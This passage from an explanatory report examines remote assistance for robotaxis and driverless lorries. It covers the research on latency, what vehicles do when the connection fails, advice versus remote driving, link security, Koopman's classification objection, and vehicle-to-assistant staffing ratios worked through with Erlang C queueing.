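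The 300 ms in Neumeier's advice is a round trip, whereas the companies' figures are mostly one way. The senator's report mistakenly puts them side by side without converting them. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues similarly list the experiment's delays as 0, 150 and 300 ms without mentioning that the simulator applied each delay twice.

Correcting the comparison makes the companies' links look worse for remote driving. If latency is equal in both directions, Waymo's round trip is 300 ms from its American centres and 500 ms from those abroad, while Nuro's is 400 ms. Motional's two figures add up to 380 ms. Only May Mobility's typical figure would stay below Neumeier's limit. This comparison doesn't establish a latency limit for remote assistance, though, and the senator's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified one.

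Later experiments also find that performance worsens gradually as delay increases, but they do not agree on a threshold. In a test of remotely driven mobile robots, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found the first significant loss of both speed and accuracy between delays of 200 and 300 ms. The study had only ten participants, judging by its reported statistics, and driving a small robot is a poor substitute for driving a car in traffic.

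Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people in a driving simulator in Munich. Without added delay, their equipment took about 413 ms to show a steering movement on the screen. They then added 100 or 300 ms and tested each delay with better and worse video. With the longer delay, drivers reversed the steering wheel more often, which suggests they were making more corrections, but their average speed hardly changed.

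The estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high with 300 ms of added delay as with 100 ms. However, crashes were too rare to establish whether the longer delay raised the rate, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 7.55 is compatible with anything from a modest fall to a sevenfold rise. The high starting delay may also have hidden part of the effect, because even the condition with the least delay exceeded Neumeier's recommended limit.

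The Munich team places more weight on the drivers' bodily responses, but those results are hard to interpret. The published table shows both a faster heart rate and a longer interval between heartbeats under longer delay, which cannot both be right.

On a real road vehicle, the steering can be a bigger problem than the network. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) analysed about 250 seconds of driving with the Luxembourg research car and found that the combined network and steering delay was generally low but could reach 750 ms. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, the car travels more than four metres in 750 ms.

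Variable delay may be harder to handle than constant delay, because a driver can learn to steer early by a constant amount. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies that support this. Neumeier's experiment did not confirm it, but it tested variable and constant delays on different roads, so the comparison was weak. Seventeen of the 28 drivers complained of unpredictable delay when it varied. Nine made the same complaint when it was a constant 300 ms each way, so people are not very good at telling the two apart.

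In all these experiments, people steered the vehicles. The closest evidence on more autonomous vehicles is a 2006 study by Luck and colleagues, which Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise. It varied both the delay and the autonomy of unmanned ground vehicles. Longer delays made tasks take longer but did not significantly worsen the driving. This is consistent with the case for giving advice instead of driving, but it is limited evidence about robotaxis in city traffic.

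### Can advice become out of date?

The senator's office argues that a slow link could lead a remote assistant to give outdated guidance and endanger the vehicle. In response, the companies point to the onboard check. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on unsafe guidance even if a tactician's picture or sound was "stale".

That answer is convincing for changes the vehicle can detect, such as a cyclist appearing in the oncoming lane. At 20 km/h, a cyclist covers 1.4 metres in 250 ms but 28 metres in five seconds, so the check would be necessary even with a perfect network.

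This argument is less convincing when the vehicle has asked for a fact it could not establish itself. Suppose a car asks whether a school bus has its warning lights on. The assistant correctly answers "no" based on the picture, but the bus driver switches the lights on a second later, so the answer is false by the time the car acts on it. If the car still cannot interpret the lights, it cannot detect the error by checking the answer against its own perception.

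The senator's office asks whether a slow connection gave the remote assistant outdated information in Waymo's school bus incident, but presents no evidence that it did.

For advice of this kind, the age of the information matters more than latency alone. If a picture is 150 ms old on arrival and an assistant studies it for four seconds, their answer is based on a scene more than four seconds old, unless they check the live video again before replying. Moving the centre closer would save a small fraction of that time. A better safeguard would be to give each answer an expiry time and have the vehicle send a new request once the answer expires. May Mobility blocks expired commands but does not specify in its letter how long a command remains valid.

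A remote assistant also needs to know how old the video image is. Neumeier's simulator displayed latency in four coloured categories, from none to high, because remote drivers would need at least that much information to react appropriately. A similar indicator could warn an assistant not to answer from a frozen image. Waymo instructs its staff to escalate when latency is significant, but does not define "significant".

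### When the connection fails

A vehicle should be able to keep driving after it loses its connection to remote assistance. Waymo designed its cars to continue until they find an appropriate place to pull over if the connection is lost or unstable. Nuro uses several backup systems to keep the link open and programs its vehicles to enter a safe state if all of them fail. German law requires a similar response when a vehicle loses its radio link to the technical supervisor.

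A Motional vehicle that loses its connection during a session moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. The company describes this as a precaution that also helps it keep track of the fleet. According to Interiano, Aurora's lorries carry out a safe manoeuvre whenever a request goes unanswered, whatever the reason.

The senator's office sees these stops as evidence that the vehicles depend on timely human information. Zoox wrote that its system can operate fully without a connection to its remote staff, including when it needs to pull over. The two positions concern different kinds of dependence, since a car may be able to brake for a pedestrian without the link but still need it to resume a trip after getting stuck. Stopping when the link fails is evidence that a car needs the link to resume a trip, not that it needs the link to brake.

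Losing the connection is more serious during remote driving, because the car no longer has a driver. Tesla checks connection quality before its cars accept direct commands, and remote driving can begin only from a standstill. Tesla does not explain in its letter what the car does if the connection fails partway through the manoeuvre. At the 10 mph limit, the car would travel about 4.5 metres for every second it took to respond.

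Pulling over may also be impossible. If the robotaxi behind the lorry loses its connection while traffic is close behind it, it can only stay where it is until the lorry leaves, the link returns or someone comes to move it. A widespread network failure could put many cars in this position at once, and the operations centre could not reach any of them remotely.

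## Why do most remote staff advise the car rather than drive it?

Most robotaxi and driverless-lorry companies let remote staff advise a vehicle but not drive it. A remote driver must cope with delay and a limited view, needs a constant network connection and can handle only one vehicle at a time. Companies also argue that a car without remote steering gives attackers less to take over, and that responsibility is clearer if the automated driving system always does the driving. Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey, only Tesla lets its staff take direct control of a car, though Waymo has a tool that comes close.

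These reasons apply mainly to remote driving at normal speed or for whole trips, and much less to steering a stuck car a few metres at walking pace.

### Delay and a limited view

In its letter, Waymo gives latency as its reason for never having used remote driving. The experiments on delayed steering support this for a car moving fast, but the drivers in Neumeier's study parked about as well with the longest delay tested as with none.

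Delay matters less when staff give advice, because the vehicle makes the quick corrections itself. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes waypoint guidance, in which a person clicks points on a camera image or map and software joins them into a path. The vehicle follows the path but may deviate from the points to take account of its surroundings. A late message delays the start of the manoeuvre but does not make the steering worse.

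There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) found only one study that compared direct driving with trajectory guidance, in which the person supplies a path and the vehicle tracks it. In that study, which used a simulation, guidance worked better with delay and on slippery roads but took longer.

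A remote driver also lacks much of what a driver in the car can feel and hear. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) lists acceleration, road gradient and pedal feel among the missing cues, and notes that people misjudge speed and depth over video. Compressing the video adds to the difficulty. In the Munich simulator, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that drivers with 300 ms of added delay kept within 2 km/h of their best-case average speed when the video ran at 2,000 kilobits per second. At 500 kilobits per second, the team could no longer show that the speeds were equivalent.

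An assistant who advises the car needs less detail from the picture than a remote driver does, although the picture is no better. To help the robotaxi behind the double-parked lorry, an assistant has to recognise that the lorry is parked. A remote driver would also have to judge whether the robotaxi's mirror will clear the lorry, which the car can measure with its own sensors. This advantage disappears when the question depends on a small detail, such as whether a distant lamp is lit.

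### One person per moving car

Someone who is steering one car cannot safely attend to another. If remote staff drove 100 robotaxis for entire trips, the company would need 100 drivers on duty at once, plus cover for breaks. This arrangement would save little labour compared with putting a driver in each car.

Occasional remote driving requires fewer people. If each of the 100 cars needs one minute of help per hour, the total is 100 minutes of work an hour, or slightly less than two people's full attention, whether they steer or advise. Requests would sometimes coincide, so the company would need more than two people, but far fewer than 100.

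Advice saves further labour only if sessions are shorter or the assistant can leave before the car has finished. Waymo's assistants return to the general pool once they have given their advice and the car proceeds. But Tener and Lanir concede that an assistant may have to watch until the vehicle has carried out a command, so it is unclear how much time commands save.

Whether the assistant has to watch the vehicle may depend on the advice. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (2026), Shi, Wolf and colleagues from German research institutes, universities and companies treat watching as optional while the vehicle stays within the conditions its system can handle. They consider continuous monitoring mandatory outside those conditions, for example when an assistant tells the vehicle that it can drive through an area where it had detected an object.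 Under this rule, companies would save the least labour on the requests where their vehicles most need a person's judgement.

### Dependence on the network

A robotaxi that is driving itself past a lorry can finish the pass if the connection fails. If a remote driver is steering, the same failure leaves the robotaxi in the oncoming lane without a driver, and even an automatic stop would keep it there.

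Engineers can reduce this danger. In *Trajectory Guidance*, Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024) tested a vehicle that detected a lost connection within 80 ms and then made an emergency stop. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) point out that a vehicle with a path drawn in advance can follow it to a standstill if the connection fails. Both remedies require the vehicle to do some of the driving itself, and a vehicle that can reliably detect obstacles and choose a safe place to stop has less need for a remote driver.

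### Security of the remote link

Interiano wrote that Aurora's lorries do not allow anyone, whether staff or outsiders, to steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. May Mobility likewise gives its assistants no access to the electronic systems that control its vehicles' movements.

This limits what an attacker could do through a remote assistant's workstation, but the attacker could still misuse anything the assistant is allowed to send, for example by giving false answers, suggesting bad routes or, at some companies, ordering cars to stop. The vehicle's own checks should keep it from driving into an obstacle it can detect, but they are less useful against a false stop order because stopping is normally the cautious choice. An attacker who stopped many cars at once could block a city's streets. Removing remote steering also doesn't secure other ways into the vehicle's systems, such as software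 updates.

Tesla has more to protect, because its staff can restart systems and unlock doors as well as drive. According to Tesla's letter, staff must use a physical device to log in before connecting to a car, and the connection is encrypted. The car also checks the link and its own condition before accepting commands. Tesla's 10 mph limit would restrict an intruder too, if the car itself enforces it.

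The other companies describe similar precautions:

- Waymo encrypts the connection, requires both ends to prove their identity, and gives each account only the tools its user is certified to operate.
- May Mobility uses digital certificates to authenticate connections to its vehicles and has a dedicated centre that monitors communications for threats.
- Motional separates parts of its network and gives staff only the access they need.
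- Zoox uses a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join.

These are the companies' own accounts. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025. Waymo told the senator that the audit covered cybersecurity, but its letter contains no detailed findings on the subject.

### Experiments on guiding and driving

Tener and Lanir asked 14 experts to try a tablet interface with commands such as "bypass from left". Twelve had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles. The experts clicked through a 175-screen prototype to deal with a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road.

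All but one participant thought commands were a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. Four of those in favour added that it depended on the situation, and one estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. At the busy junction, four participants preferred a steering wheel and pedals. One of them wanted to be able to swerve immediately if a motorcycle appeared.

Some of the difficulty came from vague commands. Several participants wanted the command "progress slowly" refined, and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance or creep forward and stop. The prototype's average usability score was 2.78 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7, close to the benchmark of 2.82 from other products. But the images did not respond like a live vehicle, and nobody drove remotely for comparison, so the study provides expert opinion on the commands but no evidence that they are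 faster or safer than remote driving.

Two other teams did compare direct driving with guidance along a drawn path. Wolf and colleagues had seven experts operate a one-tenth-scale car on a track about 30 metres long. The experts drove it directly using a steering wheel with speed buttons. In the other two versions, they drew a path on a map with a mouse or a stylus and controlled the speed separately.

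Majstorovic and colleagues used a full-size driverless taxi with passengers on board. One experienced operator took it past a mock construction site seven times with a steering wheel and pedals, then seven times by clicking waypoints.

| Test | Direct driving | Guidance along a drawn path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, median times | 80 s | 101 s with mouse and keyboard, 111 s with touchscreen | None |
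| Majstorovic and colleagues, mean times | 56.7 s | 72.6 s, including 21.4 s of planning | None reported |

Guidance took at least a quarter longer than direct driving in both tests. With the full-size taxi, planning accounted for all of the extra time. Once the taxi was moving, the guided runs took about 10% less time than the direct ones, even though the operator had drawn longer paths that kept further from obstacles. But the operator did all the direct runs first, so practice may have helped with the guided ones.

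Wolf's experts found guiding the car easier than driving it. Their median workload score, out of 100, was 34 with the mouse and 53 with the steering wheel, and they liked the wheel least. The paper reports the difference in workload as significant but gives a p-value of 0.2033, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Either the number is a misprint or the result is not significant. The wheel may also have seemed worse because its speed buttons moved as it turned and were hard to reach in corners.

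Neither test can show which method is safer. Wolf's team expected no collisions because their track had no moving obstacles or difficult narrow sections. Majstorovic and colleagues call their test a proof of concept and recommend further trials with other traffic.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of guidance by having 23 people guide simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks, with two minutes to deal with up to four requests. Participants preferred choosing from paths offered by the software to placing waypoints or dragging a line with the mouse. They resolved the fewest requests when dragging, which also required the most work. Without zooming out, getting through the roadworks took at least ten dragged lines, compared with seven sets of waypoints or three choices of path.

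Nick, Käppler and Deml tested 18 people on six driving situations in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*. Participants liked waypoints least, but the interaction methods took similar amounts of time and did not differ significantly in usability or workload.

Screen design can also affect how long guidance takes. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), guiding a vehicle with clicks took 76.7 seconds on average with a static display and 16% less with a dynamic one. A similar saving in the full-size taxi test would have removed most of the time difference between guidance and direct driving.

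Some experts still want remote staff to be able to steer. Colley and colleagues report that Brecht's team had eight experts evaluate six methods and recommended a combination of three. In one, shared control, the person steers and the onboard software corrects unsafe inputs. In the other two, the person plans a path together with the vehicle or corrects what it has perceived.

### Tesla's and Waymo's low-speed tools

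Tesla's remote staff may take direct control only after trying every other option, including short nudges forwards or backwards. Tesla wrote that they can do so when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, but also that direct input starts only from a standstill. The car's automated driving system must grant access, and the person can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes such cases as rare but gives no figures.

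Waymo's shoulder tool lets a member of the US-based Event Response Team prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

At 2 mph, a car takes about 11 seconds to travel ten metres. That is a long time to be partly in a fast lane, but much shorter than the wait for a recovery crew.

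Waymo says it does not use remote driving and describes this tool as prompting the car. But the person decides when the car moves, and the fixed steering angle largely determines where it goes. The tool would be easier to classify if Waymo explained whether the automated driving system can still stop for an obstacle during the manoeuvre.

These tools avoid most of the problems of remote driving because the car moves slowly and the person is occupied only briefly. Losing the connection is also less dangerous at this speed, provided the car then stops by itself.

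### Services built on remote driving

Some companies make remote driving their main business. Wolf and colleagues name two start-ups, Vay and Fernride, that had established business models based on direct control by 2024. When a remote driver drives for the whole trip, the vehicle doesn't need an automated driving system, so the company avoids the cost of developing one. However, it has to deal with delay, a limited view and possible loss of connection throughout the trip.

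Remote driving can make commercial sense if the vehicle needs a remote driver only part of the time. For example, a remote driver could deliver an empty hire car to a customer, then move on to another delivery while the customer drives the car. A robotaxi needs a driver for the whole of every ride, so driving it remotely would save far less labour.

Germany has separate rules for remote driving. Shi and colleagues report that its Road Traffic Remote Driving Ordinance (*Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*) has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, for a five-year period. The ordinance's full German title describes it as a set of exemptions from road traffic rules for remotely steered vehicles.

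Shi and colleagues class a Level 4 vehicle's technical supervisor under the Road Traffic Act as a remote assistant, because the vehicle must always drive itself and be able to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger someone.

### When does a drawn path become driving?

Researchers disagree about whether drawing a path for the car to follow (trajectory guidance) counts as driving it. Majstorovic and colleagues class it as remote driving, while Colley and colleagues class their version as remote assistance.

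The difference makes sense given what each vehicle could do on its own. In Colley's simulation, the vehicle controlled its speed and avoided collisions along the path. Majstorovic's taxi checked the path before setting off and then followed it automatically, but it had no separate module for avoiding collisions. Its operator had to watch throughout, was fully responsible for safety and could order an emergency stop.

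Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing assistance from driving by how the vehicle processes the person's input. They divide driving software into a sensing stage, a planning stage, and an acting stage that controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. Input counts as assistance if it goes only to the sensing or planning stage, and as driving if it goes directly to the acting stage.

The equipment in the operations centre does not determine whether remote staff are assisting a vehicle or driving it. In one example, a vehicle cannot classify a dark patch on the road as an obstacle or a shadow. An assistant uses a steering wheel to steer straight over the patch on the screen. This counts as assistance because the vehicle treats the input only as information that the patch is harmless, then plans and drives its own path.

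By the same test, a person with only a mouse could be a remote driver if the clicks went straight to the vehicle's controls. A regulator could not tell whether staff were driving or advising just by visiting an operations centre, and would need to know how the vehicle's software uses each input.

### Koopman's objection

Companies argue that advice keeps responsibility clear because the automated driving system always performs the driving task. Tener and Lanir, however, think that control is easier to assign in remote driving, where the person takes control and later hands it back. With advice, a person and a machine both influence a manoeuvre, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a crash that follows.

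Suppose an assistant approves crossing the solid line to pass the lorry, and the robotaxi then hits an oncoming cyclist. The assistant permitted the manoeuvre, but the automated driving system chose the moment and failed to avoid the cyclist. Tesla's description of its remote staff also blurs the division of responsibility, because it makes them responsible for "ensuring safe trip progression" when a car asks for help.

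Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* and argues that remote assistants can be drivers. He wrote the article in February 2026 after a Senate hearing where Waymo was asked about its staff in the Philippines. He accepts that these staff don't have full remote control of the cars, but says that recognising a traffic light's colour is part of driving, so an assistant who supplies the colour is completing the driving task.

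Waymo told the senators that an assistant's answer is "just one additional input" to the car. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal, too, has for decades been just one of several inputs to the computer that controls a car's power. He suggests that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 while it waits for help.

The companies' main reply is that the onboard system can refuse unsafe advice. This does differ from ordinary remote driving, but a car can still act on a wrong answer from remote staff to a factual question, as Waymo's school bus case showed.

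Shi and colleagues also warn that a vehicle outside its normal conditions cannot reliably avoid collisions, because an assistant's input may lead it to ignore an object it had detected. Tener and Lanir suggest letting people overrule the vehicle on a "logical constraint", such as a shadow it has mistaken for an obstacle, but not on a physical obstacle. However, the vehicle may have requested help because it could not distinguish the two.

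Koopman's use of the word "driver" only partly fits the SAE standard. Recognising objects is part of the driving task, but the standard expressly classes identifying an object as an empty bag for a vehicle as remote assistance. His Level 2 suggestion fits less well, because a person at Level 2 has to supervise the driving throughout, and a Waymo assistant may not have seen the car before the request arrives. TÜV SÜD's audit confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance, but this does not answer Koopman, who objects partly to how the industry separates assistance from driving.

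Whether the work is called advising or driving still matters for licensing, jurisdiction and accountability, especially when the assistant works in another country. Koopman argues that the important safety question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. A fair safety assessment would therefore include crashes caused by wrong advice, even if the car steered and braked correctly.

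## How many vehicles can one remote assistant serve?

Robotaxi companies have published figures that imply roughly 15 to 43 vehicles for each remote assistant on duty. Part of the gap arises because the lowest figure counts cars in driverless operation, while the highest counts every car in the fleet. An assistant can serve more vehicles if each vehicle needs help less often, each request takes less time, and a short wait does no harm. Large operations also have an advantage, because a large pool of assistants copes better than a small one when several requests happen to arrive at once.

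### Cruise's figures from 2023

The most complete figures come from Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), and they are now history. Cruise had about 400 cars when it grounded its driverless fleet in October 2023, after a collision that injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The *New York Times* reported the next month that workers intervened to help the cars every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, responded on the online forum Hacker News, and a spokesperson gave CNBC more detail. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces both replies:

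- Remote assistance was in session for 2–4% of driving time, on average, in complex urban areas.
- A car started a session every four to five miles.
- Staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds.
- There was roughly one remote assistant for every 15–20 driverless cars.

The three seconds is the wait for an answer, not the length of the session. Cruise did not publish an average session length, but it can be estimated from the other figures. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, a car takes 18 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 2–4% of that time is 22–43 seconds. Vogt wrote that many sessions were confirmations that took only seconds, so others must have lasted much longer.

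The assistants' workload may have been lighter than the 2–4% figure suggests. Many requests resolved themselves before anyone looked at them, and Cruise did not say whether it counted the time those requests were open as "in session".

GM (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi work, because of the time and resources it would take.

### The 1.5 workers per car

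The *New York Times* also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, which sounds as if a driverless car needed more people than an ordinary taxi. *Robotaxi Economics* (2023), a blog post, estimated that a ride-hailing driver earned $144 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 1.5 workers would cost $216 per car, on top of about $90 a day for the car itself. The post concluded that Cruise's "remote drivers" would cost more than the drivers they replaced.

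Vogt replied that he believed the 1.5 figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. Cruise's staffing ratio supports this. If one assistant serves 15–20 cars and earns the same $144 for an eight-hour shift, the cost is $7–10 per car.

Some of the difference could also come from counting everyone on the payroll instead of only those on duty. At Aurora, according to Interiano, remote assistance specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three. They average 42 hours a week, so staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes four people, before allowing for breaks, holidays and sickness. With the same shifts, Cruise would have employed 0.2–0.27 remote assistants per car, less than a fifth of the reported 1.5 workers.

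Cruise still had to pay the others. The blog post may therefore have been right that the company's labour costs were too high, even though it attributed them to the wrong workers.

### Waymo's 70 assistants

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, or about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty. A commentary from The AV Market Strategist, republished by HumanProgress, treats this ratio as evidence that Waymo is ahead of its Chinese competitors.

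Waymo's staffing ratio would count only vehicles in service, but the figure of 43 includes all 3,000, some of which are always charging, being cleaned or parked in a depot. Waymo told Senator Markey that its operating ratio was confidential.

Waymo's mileage allows a rough estimate of how many moving cars there are per assistant. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If moving cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are on the move at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. At 20 mph, the figure would be 17. Including cars waiting between rides would raise these figures, because those cars are in service but add no mileage. Even so, Waymo's ratio may have been well below 43 and much closer to Cruise's 15–20.

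The published figures also don't prove that Waymo's cars needed less help than Cruise's. If all 70 assistants worked without a pause, they could give Waymo's fleet about 10.6 seconds of attention per mile. Cruise's cars received help for 2–4% of driving time, or 5–10 seconds per mile at 15 mph. Waymo's cars probably did need less, since no assistant is busy every second.

The 70 assistants also do different jobs, from checking cabins to handling collisions. A company that gave cabin checks to a separate department would count fewer remote assistants for the same work.

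Waymo's figure is also out of date. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the service operated in 15 US cities by August, up from six in February. Dividing a newer fleet count by February's 70 assistants would give a meaningless ratio, because Waymo adjusts staffing as the fleet and the request rate change.

Tesla and Zoox gave no staffing ratio in their letters to the senator. May Mobility wrote only that it employs "a relatively small number" of remote assistants.

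### China's limit of three

China's formal limit is much lower. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow remote monitoring of driverless taxis, while other automated passenger and freight vehicles need trained safety staff on board. According to China Daily (2024), a company needs local government approval to monitor taxis remotely and must have at least one remote staff member for every three taxis. Global Times reports the same limit.

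Chinese companies now describe much higher ratios of vehicles to assistants. Tiancheng Lou, chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told investors in the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the company was on track for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. He credited software that could recognise more complex situations. The commentary on HumanProgress puts the company's ratio in early 2025 at one per 20.

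The same commentary states that China's requirement "has since loosened", but does not say when or how. The ministry may have changed its position, or cities may have approved higher ratios. Or the two ratios may count different kinds of workers. China Daily describes the guidelines' "security inspector" as the person responsible for overseeing a vehicle's safe operation, which sounds closer to continuous monitoring than to answering requests.

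The choice of limit greatly affects staffing. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). If all of them were in service at once, a limit of 30 vehicles per assistant would require 93 assistants on duty, and a limit of three would require 923.

A Goldman Sachs estimate appears to contradict Pony.ai's. Wong, in *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, reports that Goldman puts the current ratio at six vehicles per remote operations worker and expects 26 by 2035. Goldman may be counting all employees rather than only those on duty, but Wong does not specify. With four people needed to staff each desk around the clock, six vehicles per employee equals 24 per person on duty, which is in line with the companies' figures.

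James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, made a weaker promise in KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*. He said the ratio of staff to vehicles, counting ground support and logistics workers as well as remote staff, would not rise significantly as the fleet grows. If that ratio stays level, a fleet ten times as large needs ten times as many workers.

### A worked example

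Queueing theory can show how many assistants a fleet needs. Take a hypothetical fleet of 400 robotaxis, all in service, with figures similar to Cruise's. Each car sends 3.6 requests an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds on average, so a car needs help for 108 seconds an hour, or 3% of the time. The fleet therefore creates enough work to keep 12 assistants constantly busy (400 × 3%).

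Twelve assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. Time that assistants spend idle when requests are few cannot be used later when there are many, so the queue would keep growing unless the company had spare capacity.

The standard tool for this is the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. It gives the probability that a request has to wait because every assistant is busy. If *a* is the workload (here 12) and *c* is the number of assistants, then:

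P(wait) = T ÷ (S + T)

where T = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for every k from 0 to c − 1.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, that most sessions are short and a few are long, that any free assistant can take any request, and that every request stays in the queue until someone answers it. The share of requests that have to wait is 70% with 13 assistants, about 20% with 16, and 2.4% with 20.

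If the company instead gives each of its 20 assistants a fixed set of 20 cars, the workload and number of staff stay the same, and each assistant is still busy 60% of the time. But a car now has to wait whenever its own assistant is busy, even if the other 19 are free, so about 60% of requests wait. The figure is 57% in a more exact model, which accounts for the fact that a car already waiting does not send a second request.

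The table also includes two arrangements in between, in which small teams share a set of cars.

| Arrangement of the 20 assistants | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| One pool for all 400 cars | 2.4% | 4 s |
| Two teams of 10, each with 200 cars | 10% | 8 s |
| Four teams of 5, each with 100 cars | 24% | 15 s |
| Each assistant alone with 20 cars | 60% | 75 s |

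This could determine whether a robotaxi waiting behind a double-parked lorry gets an answer almost immediately or blocks traffic for more than a minute.

The pooled version of the model, in which assistants share requests, fits Cruise's figures quite well. Staff answer about 99% of requests within three seconds, compared with Cruise's "more than 98%". If each assistant had a fixed set of cars, they would answer only about 42% that quickly. Cruise almost certainly shared requests among its assistants, unless its cars needed human attention far less than 2–4% of the time.

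A real pool of assistants is less flexible than the one in the model because certification rules such as Waymo's divide the staff into smaller groups. Some requests may wait while assistants in other groups are idle.

### Larger fleets need fewer assistants per car

Pooling also explains why a large fleet can have more vehicles per assistant even if its software is no better. The next table keeps the same 3% workload per car and shows how many assistants each fleet needs so that no more than 5% of requests wait.

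| Cars in service | Workload, in assistants | Assistants needed | Cars per assistant | Time each assistant is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 7 | 20% |
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 43% |
| 400 | 12 | 19 | 21 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 90 | 108 | 28 | 83% |

The ratio is four times as high for the largest fleet as for the smallest, although each car needs the same amount of help. Vogt expected this effect at Cruise. He wrote that the company had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to handle local bursts of requests, and that a larger fleet would need fewer assistants per car.

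Growth can raise the ratio of cars to assistants only up to a limit. If each car needs help 3% of the time, one assistant can serve at most 33 cars on average, however large the pool. To exceed that, the company has to reduce how often each car needs help or how long each request takes.

### When many cars ask at once

The benefit of pooling assistants depends on cars needing help at different times. It disappears if one event stops many cars at once, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

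Wong describes such an event at Pony.ai. In September 2025, hail over Beijing made the company's robotaxis pull over by themselves. A remote assistant, whom Wong calls Yu Fei, spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and phoning any passengers still inside. The cars had done what Level 4 vehicles should do, but their stops created a lot of work for the people in the operations centre.

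In the worked example, suppose a storm stops 100 of the 400 cars and each needs five minutes of attention. That adds 500 minutes of work. The other 300 cars still occupy nine assistants on average, which leaves 11 of the 20 for the backlog. They need at least 45 minutes to clear it, whereas a car usually waits only a few seconds for help.

A bigger pool of assistants doesn't help if the event affects the same share of a bigger fleet. With 4,000 cars, 200 assistants and 1,000 stopped cars, the backlog still takes 45 minutes to clear. Efficient staffing saves money by removing the idle time that a small fleet has in reserve, but it also makes the backlog last longer. The fleet of 3,000 cars in the table needs only 108 assistants on an ordinary day, so if a quarter of its cars stopped, clearing the backlog would take more than an hour and a half.

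Sharing staff between cities gives some protection, because hail in Beijing does not stop cars in Guangzhou. A company can also keep people on call, or withdraw cars from service when its assistants are overloaded, as Zoox does. Withdrawing cars limits new requests but does not help cars that are already stuck.

Waymo bases its staffing on request rates by city and time of day, and on its forecasts of trips and mileage. That should work for predictable surges, such as Friday nights, but a forecast based on ordinary days gives little warning of a power cut.

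### What changes the ratio

The workload is the number of cars multiplied by the request rate per car and the average time an assistant spends on each request. Halving either the request rate or the time per request halves the workload.

Better software reduces the request rate. Wong quotes a Pony.ai assistant who remembers robotaxis stopping behind a parked vehicle and waiting for guidance. Now they can usually drive round it on their own. But requests from passengers do not fall in the same way. Pony.ai's assistants also remind riders to fasten their seat belts and help them with forgotten earphones, and one calmed a rider who was frightened by an ordinary U-turn. When a pop group played in Guangzhou in 2026, many of the people leaving had never used a robotaxi and called to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change destination. If assistants also handle these calls, the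 number of vehicles each can serve depends partly on the passengers.

Shorter sessions also raise the number of vehicles each assistant can serve. Cutting the average from 30 to 20 seconds would reduce the workload in the example from 12 assistants to eight. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional measures how long its assistants take to connect and resolve a request. Putting too much weight on speed may lead to hastier answers, and avoiding a wrong answer about a school bus matters more than saving ten seconds.

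The number of assistants also depends on how quickly they must respond. To answer 98% of requests within three seconds, the fleet of 400 needs 20 assistants. If a one-minute wait is acceptable, 14 assistants can answer 99% of requests in time, and the ratio rises from 20 cars per assistant to 29. Nearly half of the requests would then wait, usually for only a few seconds. That may be fine for a car in a quiet side street, but not for one in front of a fire station. A company could keep the smaller staff and have them answer urgent requests first, provided the car can detect that its request is urgent.

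### What the ratio means for cost

Raising a low ratio saves far more than raising one that is already high. The table assumes that an assistant costs $30 an hour.

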